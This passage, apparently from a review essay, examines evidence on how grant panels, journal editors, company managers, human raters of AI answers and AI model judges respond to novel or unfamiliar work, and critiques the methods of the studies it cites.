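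Both methods detect unusual combinations, which are only one kind of novelty. A proposal to test an unorthodox explanation of a well-studied disease could have ordinary keywords, and a new concept has no keyword until librarians add one. Some pairs of terms have never occurred together because nobody had a good reason to combine them. The essay *How should novelty be valued in science?* criticizes how scientists now use "novelty" for anything from showing a well-known phenomenon in a new system to testing a hypothesis without precedent, and a keyword count could easily rank the first above the second. The measures also compare a project with the whole literature rather than with what its evaluator has read.

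### A grant competition with random assignment

Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl ran their experiment in a real competition for research on hormone-related disease at an American medical school. It attracted 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The best twelve won $2,500 each and helped to shape a second round worth $1 million in grants. The 142 evaluators were researchers at the school who had published an average of 101 papers each. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, for a total of 2,130 scores, without knowing who had written the proposals or what the other evaluators thought.

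Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each evaluator was to each proposal by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Moving from the closest pairing to the most distant raised the score by about 0.9 to 1.1 points, depending on the analysis, and the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. This is a causal effect because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random. The researchers think specialists notice more of a proposal's weaknesses. If the closest experts had evaluated each proposal, its rank would have moved by about 32 places out of 150 on average.

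A proposal far from an evaluator's own work is unfamiliar to that evaluator, so in this sense unfamiliarity helped the proposal. Greul and colleagues found the reverse among car-company employees, who gave higher ratings to ideas they knew. The findings may differ because recognising an idea is a different kind of familiarity from being able to find its faults.

Boudreau and colleagues estimate a penalty of 2.67 points for the most novel proposal relative to the least novel, with a standard error of 0.64. The penalty comes almost entirely from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel ones, a little more novelty went with a higher score, so these reviewers seem to have wanted some originality but disliked a lot of it.

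This estimate is much less secure than the one for closeness, because researchers can't assign novelty to proposals at random. Before any adjustment, the correlation between novelty and score is −0.03, a difference of about 0.3 points between the least and most novel proposals. The other 2.4 points appear only after the researchers adjust for topic, the author's publication record and features such as the number of figures. They had that information for 689 of the scores, or roughly 49 proposals at about 14 evaluators each, and with adjustments for individual keywords, few of those proposals can have been similar enough to compare. Some other estimates from the same analysis look implausible, such as a loss of 1.1 points for each additional figure and a gain of 1.9 for an introductory section. However, the novelty penalty stayed between 2.7 and 3.1 points when the researchers added further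 adjustments.

An earlier version of the paper by Boudreau and colleagues describes the penalty more modestly. A one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, and doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of that drop.

Even a well-established penalty for novelty might be justified, because novel proposals could be worse on average. Boudreau and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out. But they argue that if novel work were worse, it should also be more variable, whereas evaluators' scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than for the rest. However, scores can stay close together even when the projects differ a great deal, because a careful evaluator pulls uncertain readings towards the average. In the first section's example, this gives best estimates a standard deviation of about 9 for familiar work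 and only 5.5 for unfamiliar work.

### Reviewers who see other reviewers' scores

Reviewers on a panel usually learn each other's opinions. To study how this affects their scores, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran experiments in two medical grant competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, evaluators saw a range of scores attributed to other reviewers and could revise their own. The researchers had made these scores up, so whether they were higher or lower did not depend on the proposal's merits.

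Evaluators changed their own scores more after seeing lower scores than after seeing higher ones. The simplest comparison exaggerates this difference, because evaluators who gave an 8 out of 8 could only see lower scores and had plenty of room to move down, while those who gave a 1 could only see higher ones. Comparing evaluators with middling first scores is fairer, because they could have seen either lower or higher scores. The table shows the average change in points, relative to evaluators whose own score lay within the range they saw.

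| Comparison | After lower scores | After higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| Middling first scores only | −0.63 | +0.56 |
| Middling, same first score | −0.66 | +0.50 |
| Middling, same evaluator and first score | −0.91 | +0.51 |

The asymmetry in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. It is larger again in the last row, but that row is based on fewer reviews. Its direction is the same in every row, but its size is uncertain.

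The evaluators' written explanations from the second competition are consistent with this. After evaluators saw lower scores, 85% of their comments dealt with the proposal's merits, mostly its weaknesses, compared with 74% after they saw higher scores. Those who saw higher scores more often wrote that they trusted their own judgment. These revisions can change which proposals win. Lane and colleagues picked out 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real scores, and re-ranked the proposals. Four of the top ten in one competition and two of the top five in the other lost their places.

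Lane and colleagues did not measure how novel or risky any proposal was, so the link to conservatism is an inference. The link would hold if novel proposals attract more low scores, or more mixed ones, as Johnson and Proudfoot found for business pitches. It seems doubtful that scientists give novel work more mixed scores, because Boudreau and colleagues found no extra disagreement over novel proposals, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found none over novel manuscripts.

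*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) gave scientists a series of choices between projects and found that they preferred to fund those that divided reviewers. The preference was strongest among scientists who knew most about a proposal's subject. The paper estimates that acting on this preference at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) would change the marginal funding decision for a tenth of projects. Agencies usually rank proposals by average score, which doesn't reflect how much reviewers disagree.

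### Large funding programmes

Studies of real funding decisions mostly find that researchers who do novel or risky work fare worse. The largest recent study is *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. It examines renewal decisions for more than 100,000 of the NIH's standard research grants from 1980 to 2015. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk in four ways: results at the extremes of success or failure, work that disrupted its field, a change of direction by the investigator, and work that stood out from what others in the field were doing. The NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates by all four measures, and the penalty was larger for new investigators and in more novel areas of research.

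Four measures that agree are more convincing than one, since each misses different things. But renewal decisions come after several years of work, and risky projects fail more often, so a panel that declines to renew a failed project may be judging it correctly. An investigator who has changed direction may also prefer to apply for a new grant. The adjustments for investigator, institution and grant account for some of this, but the remaining gap in renewal rates is still not a measure of prejudice.

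The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund "high-risk/high-gain" research, so a penalty for risky work there would conflict with its purpose. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) examined its early competitions in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*. According to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022), applicants with a history of risky research were less likely to win, especially early in their careers. This was also true of applicants who had produced high-gain publications. This last comparison comes closer than most to holding quality equal, because those applicants' earlier risky research had succeeded.

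*Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, the earlier version, measures novelty by the applicants' past publications, which is a weakness because a scientist with an adventurous record can submit a cautious proposal. The panel may have been reacting to something else in the record, such as papers scattered across several fields. Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim* reports another explanation from the study, that panels overwhelmed with proposals took short cuts.

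Science|Business' *Novel ideas, bold bets* praises the study's rigour but defends the panels by listing ERC grantees' successes, including a prototype quantum internet. These successes show that the panels chose some excellent projects, but a list of winners cannot show whether they also rejected better ones.

Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, used data on every application to a leading Swiss funding programme. Scientists with a record of novel research were more likely to apply, but evaluators gave them lower ratings and they won funding less often. Their lower ratings could arise without bias, because scientists who apply more readily may also submit weaker proposals.

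### Journals that accept more novel papers

Teplitskiy and colleagues found the opposite at journals. They analyzed confidential review files for about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to two leading biology journals, *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 47 physics journals. The files included rejected manuscripts, which earlier studies of journals usually lacked. The most novel fifth of manuscripts were accepted 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the average acceptance rate was 32%.

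Editors were responsible for most of this preference for novelty. Overall, reviewers' recommendations had little to do with novelty, though reviewers at the physics journals slightly preferred it. Editors at *Cell* sent the most novel manuscripts out for review 14.5 percentage points more often than the least novel. Among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, the editors' acceptance rate was 18 percentage points higher for the most novel than for the least novel.

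Conventionality helped even more, giving the most conventional fifth of manuscripts a 20-point advantage over the least conventional, although *Cell* itself went against this pattern. Manuscripts that drew on an unusually wide range of journals for their length did worse. These editors rewarded a few surprising combinations in otherwise conventional work, which is compatible with Boudreau's finding that moderate novelty did no harm.

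Teplitskiy and colleagues usually calculated novelty from the published version of a paper, so they had to leave out most rejected manuscripts that they couldn't trace to a later publication. About half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions are missing, and the physics analysis uses 6,785 of 44,350 submissions. This is a serious weakness because the omissions could create an apparent preference for novelty. Suppose a journal receives 100 familiar and 100 novel manuscripts and accepts 20 of each. If 60 of the rejected familiar manuscripts appear elsewhere but only 40 of the rejected novel ones do, the data will show acceptance rates of 25% for familiar work and 33% for novel work, even though the journal accepted both at the same rate.

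Nobody knows whether novel manuscripts disappear more often. The researchers had the original versions of some *Cell* submissions, and novelty measured from those also predicted acceptance, which is reassuring. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process* (Information Matters, 2022) presents work by Liang, Mao and Li on about 700,000 publications, in which journals took longer to handle more novel papers. The delay could come from resistance or from more careful reading.

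If grant panels penalise novelty and journals don't, the reason may be that panels judge research before the results are in and journals judge it afterwards. Teplitskiy and colleagues favour this explanation, which comes from a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom. Scientists value results that change their minds, and only a result they thought unlikely can do that. An unbiased reviewer who gives a hypothesis a one-in-ten chance expects a project that tests it to fail, and would reject the proposal. Once the experiment has worked, the same reviewer has evidence for the hypothesis, finds the paper exciting and would accept it.

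Under this model, unfamiliar solutions should suffer least where evaluators can check results directly and most where they have to guess from a plan. This matters for AI agents too, because an evaluator can run the code an agent has finished, which makes it more like a manuscript than a proposal. The NIH renewals fit the model less well, since the panels could see several years of results and the riskier grants still did worse. But renewal applicants were also asking for money for work they hadn't done yet.

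### Experts and decision-makers in companies

Inside companies, the people who understand an idea are often different from the people who approve it. *Do you see what I see?* (*Research Policy*, 2025) examines the effects of expertise and the decision-making role separately. In an experiment, expertise made people better at recognising novel ideas and more likely to select them, while being assigned the role of decision-maker had the opposite effect. Expertise also increased the selection of novel ideas less among people in that role. The researchers found the same opposing effects in 11 months of data from an international firm's idea-collection platform.

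Evaluators may select few novel ideas because they don't recognise the novelty, or because they recognise it and still turn the ideas down. A manager who must find the budget and answer for a failure has reasons for caution that an adviser lacks, though some of that caution may protect only the manager and not the company. Selecting more novel ideas doesn't show that the experts chose better unless those ideas went on to succeed.

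Responsibility for a decision does not always make people conservative. Editors at *Cell*, who decide what gets published, favoured novelty more than the reviewers who advised them. An editor gains from publishing a widely cited paper and loses little from publishing one that is ignored, whereas a manager may lose a lot if a project fails. The effect of responsibility probably depends on what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose. The effect of expertise also varies. Boudreau's specialists were harsher on everything close to their own field, but they penalised novelty about as much as other evaluators did.

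### The unknown fate of rejected work

Evaluators' decisions prevent most of the research that could show whether a low score was a mistake. Citing earlier studies, Boudreau and colleagues report that scientists abandon a third to a half of rejected proposals, along with the line of research. In an entry on the experiment in the Innovation Growth Lab's trial database, they acknowledge that evaluators may be reasonably allowing for the lower success rates of novel work. If a rejected experiment is never run, no one learns whether that allowance was right.

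Researchers often use citations to judge the work that did go ahead, but novel papers gain citations unevenly. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan counted a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to more distant pairs. Novel papers had more variable citation counts and took longer to gain recognition. They were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years, and they were cited more in other fields but not in their own. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors (a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited) than the papers' other features would predict.

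Short-term citation counts are a biased measure of whether reviewers judged novel work correctly. A panel that checks its past decisions against three years of citations could conclude that it was right to doubt novel work, when that work had not yet been recognized. Reviewers also usually come from a paper's home field, where novel papers have no citation advantage.

Studies of published papers usually find that novel ones earn more citations over longer periods. This does not by itself show that journals set a higher bar for novel papers. The test for a higher bar proposed in the first section applies to papers that barely passed, and averages over all accepted papers can mislead. Suppose familiar and novel papers both average 50 in quality, with standard deviations of 10 and 15, and a journal with perfect judgment accepts everything above 60. The accepted familiar papers average about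 65 and the accepted novel ones about 69, only because the quality of novel papers varies more.

Manuscripts rejected by one journal are often published in another, so their later citations can be compared with those of accepted manuscripts. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) made this comparison for manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals. Editors and reviewers generally chose well, but the journals had rejected the 14 manuscripts that later became the most cited. Editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them for review.

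Those 14 were serious misses, but they may not have been novel, since Siler and colleagues measured popularity. They also don't show that a different policy would have done better overall, because editors can reject fewer future successes only by accepting more papers that have little impact. Grant agencies could get stronger evidence by funding a random sample of proposals that panels score just below the cut-off, then following the novel and familiar ones long enough to allow for late recognition.

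## How people rate the outputs of AI models

Researchers can look for bias without running a new experiment because developers have already recorded tens of thousands of human judgments of AI answers. Reward models learn from such judgments, so bias in the judgments can affect a trained model more directly than bias on a grant panel can. But nobody collected these records to study novelty, so researchers have to work out afterwards how familiar and how good each answer was.

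In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) predicted that raters would favour text with a high probability under a base model (a language model trained only to predict text). They call this preference typicality bias. They based the prediction on the mere exposure effect and on people's habit of mistaking ease of reading for quality. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper in 2026.

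### Typicality bias in HelpSteer

The equation that Zhang and colleagues propose for a rater's score is

score = true quality + α × log-probability under the base model + noise.

The weight α (alpha) measures how much typicality counts. If α is zero, raters ignore it. If α is positive, they score the more typical of two equally good answers higher. The noise term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

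P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality gap + α × typicality gap)).

When two answers are equal in quality, only α can move the choice between them away from 50/50. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for such pairs in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They treated correctness as the true quality and helpfulness as the score, and found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating.

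They measured typicality as the average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then estimated how well the difference in typicality between two answers predicted which one was rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

A gap of 1 in average log-probability means that one answer's tokens are, on average, about 2.7 times as probable as the other's. At that gap, an α of 0.57 gives the more typical answer a 64% chance of winning. Most of the matched pairs have smaller gaps. The published odds ratios imply a standard deviation of about 0.6, and at a gap of that size the more typical answer wins about 59% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also analysed all 28,283 pairs, matched or not, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor.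 The estimates of α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

The equation multiplies α by the log-probability of the whole answer, but the estimates of α are based on the average log-probability per token. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 per unit of the average is only about 0.003 per unit of the total. Zhang and colleagues put the published α into a formula for training to explain mode collapse (the narrowing of a trained model's outputs to a few common answers). Anyone who does this has to decide whether raters respond to the total or the average.

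### Equal correctness is not equal quality

Two correct answers can differ in how helpful they are, because one may be better organised or closer to what the person wanted to know. Typical text may also be clearer, and raters are right to mark clearer answers as more helpful. Some of α could therefore reflect clarity rather than bias.

Length could also contribute. Tokens late in a long text tend to be easier to predict because the model has more context, so longer answers often have a higher average log-probability. Lambert's textbook notes that raters also tend to reward long answers. The analyses of HelpSteer adjust for correctness but not for length.

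The correctness ratings also came from people, which causes two opposite errors in α. First, the ratings are coarse, so two answers with the same mark can still differ in correctness. Because mistakes are often improbable, the less typical answer will on average contain more of them, which would inflate α. Second, if raters mistake ease of reading for correctness, they have already marked typical answers too high. Matching on those marks would hide part of the bias and make α too small. An answer key made independently of the raters would remove both errors.

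HelpSteer therefore supports only the conclusion that people reward something that correlates with typicality and that their correctness ratings don't capture. This suggests a bias against unfamiliar responses, but it is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison in Greul's bicycle experiment.

Four other datasets in the paper's appendix add only limited evidence. Zhang and colleagues drew 2,500 pairs from each and used five base models to check how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one. The rate was 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance. But the pairs were not matched on correctness, so raters who simply preferred correct answers would produce the same pattern. The rate was generally higher with larger base models, which may measure typicality better but may also be better at assigning high probability to correct statements. Some of the preferences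 also did not come from humans, since GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, and Skywork Preference mixes sources.

Chat answers also differ from agents' solutions, because two answers may differ in typicality through phrasing alone, while an unfamiliar solution uses a different method. Programmers have long written about the repeated-squaring method for Fibonacci numbers, so a base model may assign that code a fairly high probability even when the evaluator has never seen it. An evaluator who checks only the final state of a database doesn't read the agent's text. HelpSteer's α can't be applied to either case.

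### Forced choices, hurry and strain

In experiments, people rated creative ideas lower when they were frightened or had just argued that every problem has only one correct solution. Rating AI outputs for pay could put people in a similar frame of mind. Some raters have to pick a winner even when they think both answers are fine, and raters who can't check a technical answer have to guess. Time pressure is less clearly a cause, because in Blair and Mumford's experiment the students without a deadline were the ones who passed over original ideas when recommending projects for funding.

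Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings have no real preference behind them. Part of their evidence comes from two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the same number of raters at random would also reverse some close votes, so only the reversals beyond that baseline are evidence against the inconsistent raters. The verdicts also concern harm, and a rater who is inconsistent about harm does not necessarily favour familiar answers.

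Ghafouri and colleagues draw on older research on surveys and decisions to explain why raters are inconsistent. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later survey researchers found that results changed dramatically when people could reply "I don't know". Ghafouri and colleagues infer that forced answers and time pressure have similar effects on people who rate AI outputs. They think raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they expect the most inconsistency in abstract, value-laden or unfamiliar judgments.

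Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that developers often discard or downweight items on which raters disagree. Johnson and Proudfoot found that people disagree more about novel business pitches and films. If people also disagree more about unfamiliar AI answers, developers would be discarding or downweighting those answers even when their average rating was as high as that of familiar ones. This is a conjecture, and it may be wrong, since the grant reviewers in Boudreau's competition did not disagree more about novel proposals.

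Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, discuss raters whose state of mind changes under stressful or distressing work. They present a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for testing them, but no results. Their mathematical point is sound, though, and applies to any lasting influence on raters: collecting more labels under the same conditions measures the biased preference more precisely but does not remove the bias. Suppose relaxed raters choose equally between familiar and unfamiliar answers of the same quality, while strained raters choose the familiar one 60% of the time. If strained raters supply 30% of the labels, the familiar answer wins 53% of the time overall.

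It is unclear whether strain has any such effect on preference ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of strain among annotation workers comes from safety labelling and content moderation. Preference datasets usually record the prompt, the answers and the choice, and often the time, but they seldom record how long the rater had been working or what they had read earlier. An experiment could test for the effect by giving some randomly chosen raters a time limit, or a "can't tell" button, and estimating α separately for each group.

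### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Experts sometimes prefer work that looks new. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas for new ways of prompting language models from 49 natural language processing researchers with ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system looked up related papers, generated 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small check, experts trying to tell AI ideas from human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

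In a study by Si and colleagues, 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews of AI and human ideas without knowing where each idea came from. On average, they rated the AI ideas higher for novelty (5.64 out of 10 against 4.84). This difference was statistically significant whether each review, each idea or each reviewer was counted as one data point. The reviewers rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly better overall (4.85 against 4.68), but both differences could be due to chance.

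Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their novelty scores (0.73) and barely with their feasibility scores (0.10). If these reviewers had disliked unfamiliar ideas, the correlation with novelty should have been low or negative. That correlation may be inflated, because the same person gave both scores and a general liking for an idea could have raised both.

The human ideas were not the researchers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 came up with their idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer. Reviewers could misjudge novelty too. In 80 of the reviews they linked to existing papers to show that a method was not new, but they may have missed other overlaps. Only about 200 of every 4,000 AI ideas were distinct, so an idea that was new to a reviewer could be one the model produces repeatedly.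 Si and colleagues scored ideas one at a time, which can't reveal this repetition. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the whole distribution of AI ideas with the ideas in published papers.

Grant agencies seldom learn what a rejected proposal would have produced. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, avoided this problem by recruiting 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received a random idea. The AI system had produced 24 of these ideas and people had produced 19. The researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the method itself. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews without knowing whether the ideas came from the AI system or a person.

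| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure, and their scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas. They ended up below the human ideas, but this gap is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. It is significant on every measure except novelty when each review counts separately, although several reviews of one project are not independent evidence.

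Part of the fall was probably regression to the mean, because the first scores were noisy. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and compared which ideas each half put in the top or bottom quarter, the halves agreed 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had started with an expected effectiveness of 6.00, above the average of about 5.5 for AI ideas in the first study, while the human ideas they carried out had started at 4.83, below the human average of 5.10. If both groups had returned fully to their averages, that would explain about two fifths of the difference between their changes in effectiveness.

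The reviewers' comments suggest an explanation for the rest. Before anyone had run the experiments, reviewers often assumed an idea would work when they judged it. One began a favourable verdict with "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Afterwards, they could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative or needed a lot of computing. In six of the AI projects, researchers had also replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those projects did not change the result.

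It is odd that the novelty scores of the AI ideas fell by a full point, because running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. Reviewers who had the finished paper and its code may have recognised familiar techniques that the proposal had described in impressive terms. Stricter new reviewers can't fully explain the drop, since the novelty scores of the human ideas stayed the same.

Teplitskiy and colleagues think the gap between grant panels and journals probably arises because reviewers doubt an unlikely idea until it has worked. Here reviewers did the opposite, rating untested plans generously and becoming less favourable once they saw results. They had no budget to protect, and the review form asked them directly about novelty and excitement. A more sceptical evaluator would have come closer to the later scores, so rating these ideas somewhat lower would have been justified.

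The comparison is between AI and human authors, whose ideas differed in more than familiarity, so it can't show how the same reviewers would treat an unfamiliar idea that was as good as a familiar one. It covers only prompting methods and a model from mid-2024, so it is better evidence about evaluators than about what current models can invent.

### The same expert a few weeks later

Experts also rate the same idea differently at different times. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. Each session included six AI ideas and one human-written idea taken from a recent paper in the participant's field. Participants did not know in advance that the human-written idea would be the same in both sessions.

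The overall rating rose by 0.44 points between the two sessions, on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% range runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average may not have changed, and the "drift" in the paper's title is uncertain. The evidence that individual researchers were inconsistent is stronger. The reliability of their ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the sessions, and one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. The importance that researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

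Random inconsistency doesn't favour familiar ideas and averages out over many raters, but a shift in everyone's standards does not average out and can make a system look better than it is. Zhang, Wang and Chen adjusted a model judge to match the ratings from their first session, then used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch. However, the score for a human-written idea rated in both sessions rose by more than that. When the researchers subtracted each person's change on that idea, the gain disappeared (−0.16, with a range from −0.77 to 0.45).

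That subtraction assumes that the repeated idea's rating rose because people had become more lenient. But every participant had already seen that idea, and Zhang, Wang and Chen acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of familiarity. If familiarity raised the rating, the correction was too large for the new AI ideas, which had no such advantage, and it may have cancelled a real improvement. Among AI ideas that appeared in only one session, the gain was 0.57 points before the correction and 0.12 after it. Giving half of the participants a different human-written idea in the second session would separate a change in standards from the effect of familiarity.

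## Controlled tests of AI models as judges

Model judges are easier to experiment on than human raters because people remember the answers they have read. A researcher can show a model the same pair of answers many times, swap their order or change one sentence of the instructions, and see whether the verdict changes.

The experiments tend to mix the question of whether model judges favour text they find probable, as human raters seem to, with the question of whether they can recognise a new idea when asked. A judge that favours probable text might still pick out the newer of two ideas, and one that is bad at recognising novelty won't necessarily mark new ideas down, because its mistakes could go either way.

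### A preference for probable text

Studies of model judges usually measure typicality by perplexity, which is calculated from the average log-probability per token:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token).

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means more typical text.

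Two studies from 2024 found that model judges favour familiar text. In one, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara had a model rate news summaries. It preferred summaries with lower perplexity, meaning text that is more predictable to a language model, and they called this familiarity bias. On its own, this preference could reflect good judgment, since garbled summaries also have high perplexity. But experts had already rated these summaries, which came from the SummEval collection, so the model's ratings can be compared with theirs.

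Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, investigated why GPT-4 favoured its own answers when it acted as a judge. They compared model verdicts with human verdicts and found that the models rated low-perplexity answers (text that is more predictable to the model) more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. They concluded that judges favour their own writing because it is familiar to them, not because they wrote it.

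Comparing model judges with human judges can understate the models' bias, because people may share it. If people score a typical answer 0.3 points higher than it deserves and a model judge scores it 0.5 points higher, the comparison will show a bias of only 0.2, and the other 0.3 will be mistaken for quality. Measuring the full 0.5 would require an answer key that doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

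Newer studies bear on these findings only indirectly. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro score research questions written by six models, including the two judges. Neither judge rated its own questions highest. On a 0-to-3 originality scale, Gemini gave GPT-5.5's best questions an average of 2.67 and its own 2.39, while DeepSeek gave GPT-5.5's 2.91 and its own 2.67. GPT-5.5 may have written better questions, so these scores don't rule out a modest self-preference.

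Another result suggests that the preference for probable text is less relevant to unfamiliar solutions. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 573 unconventional solutions to practical puzzles that require using everyday objects in ways they weren't designed for. They paired these with conventional solutions written by language models and rephrased both sets in a consistent style. Average perplexity was nearly the same for the two sets, at 13.98 for the unconventional solutions and 14.11 for the conventional ones, with standard deviations of nearly 5. A judge that strongly preferred probable text would have had no reason to favor the conventional solutions, because the unconventional ones were unusual in their methods rather than their wording.

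This probably doesn't hold everywhere. In a mathematical proof or a program, an unusual method often involves unusual symbols and an unusual order of steps, so the method and the wording are harder to separate. Still, a measured preference for low perplexity doesn't by itself show a preference for conventional methods.

### One sentence about reviewers

To test whether judges recognise novelty, researchers need ideas whose novelty they already know. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (*Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, 2026) used papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They used a language model to find passages where reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with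 a rating in the top tenth of its area. A paper counted as less novel if it met the opposite of each criterion. The judges saw only the abstracts, with the experimental results removed.

Another set of ideas came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given the name of a research area and asked for a novel idea, with one attempt and no access to the literature. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each of these ideas was less novel than the highly rated papers. To check this strong assumption, they asked a computer science professor to compare 30 pairs without knowing which idea was which. They chose 25 of the pairs because their best judge had got them wrong. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30. This is reassuring, but it is one person's opinion on a small part of the set.

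Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic served as judges. For each pair, a judge gave six verdicts, three with the ideas in each order, and the idea chosen more often won. A tie counted as an error. One version of the instructions told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another version left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. Neither version indicated the correct answer.

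Without the sentence about reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with an AI idea fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. The finding that the judge is unstable doesn't depend on the labels, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

When the instructions left out the reviewers, nearly every verdict that changed moved away from the published paper, towards the AI idea or a tie. Let a be the share of pairs that the judge got right only with the reviewers mentioned, and b the share that it got right only without them. The gap in accuracy is a − b = 52.6%. The judge changed its verdict on 55.8% of pairs, so a + b is at most 55.8%, and b is at most 1.6%. The wording of the instructions therefore made the judge lean in one direction.

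A preference for probable text would produce this shift if the AI ideas were also the more typical text. But when Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in a shared format and repeated the largest changes, the verdicts moved in the same directions, so differences in prose style can't easily explain the shift.

The same edit affected the judges differently. On pairs of human papers, leaving out the reviewers lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by about 21 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 7. GPT-5.4 was the steadier judge on human papers but not on AI ideas, so testing the two on human papers alone would have been misleading.

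The judges also rated ideas one at a time as novel enough for a top conference or not. The original instructions defined novelty and warned the judge not to give credit for trivial contributions. The table shows what happened when the researchers took out the warning, and when they took out the criteria altogether. The scores are out of 100 and average two F1 scores, one for the novel ideas and one for the rest. (F1 combines the share of a judge's "novel" verdicts that are right with the share of novel ideas that it finds, and is low if either is low.)

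| Judge | Original instructions | No warning about trivial ideas | No criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1 | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 69.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.5 | 70.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 64.6 |

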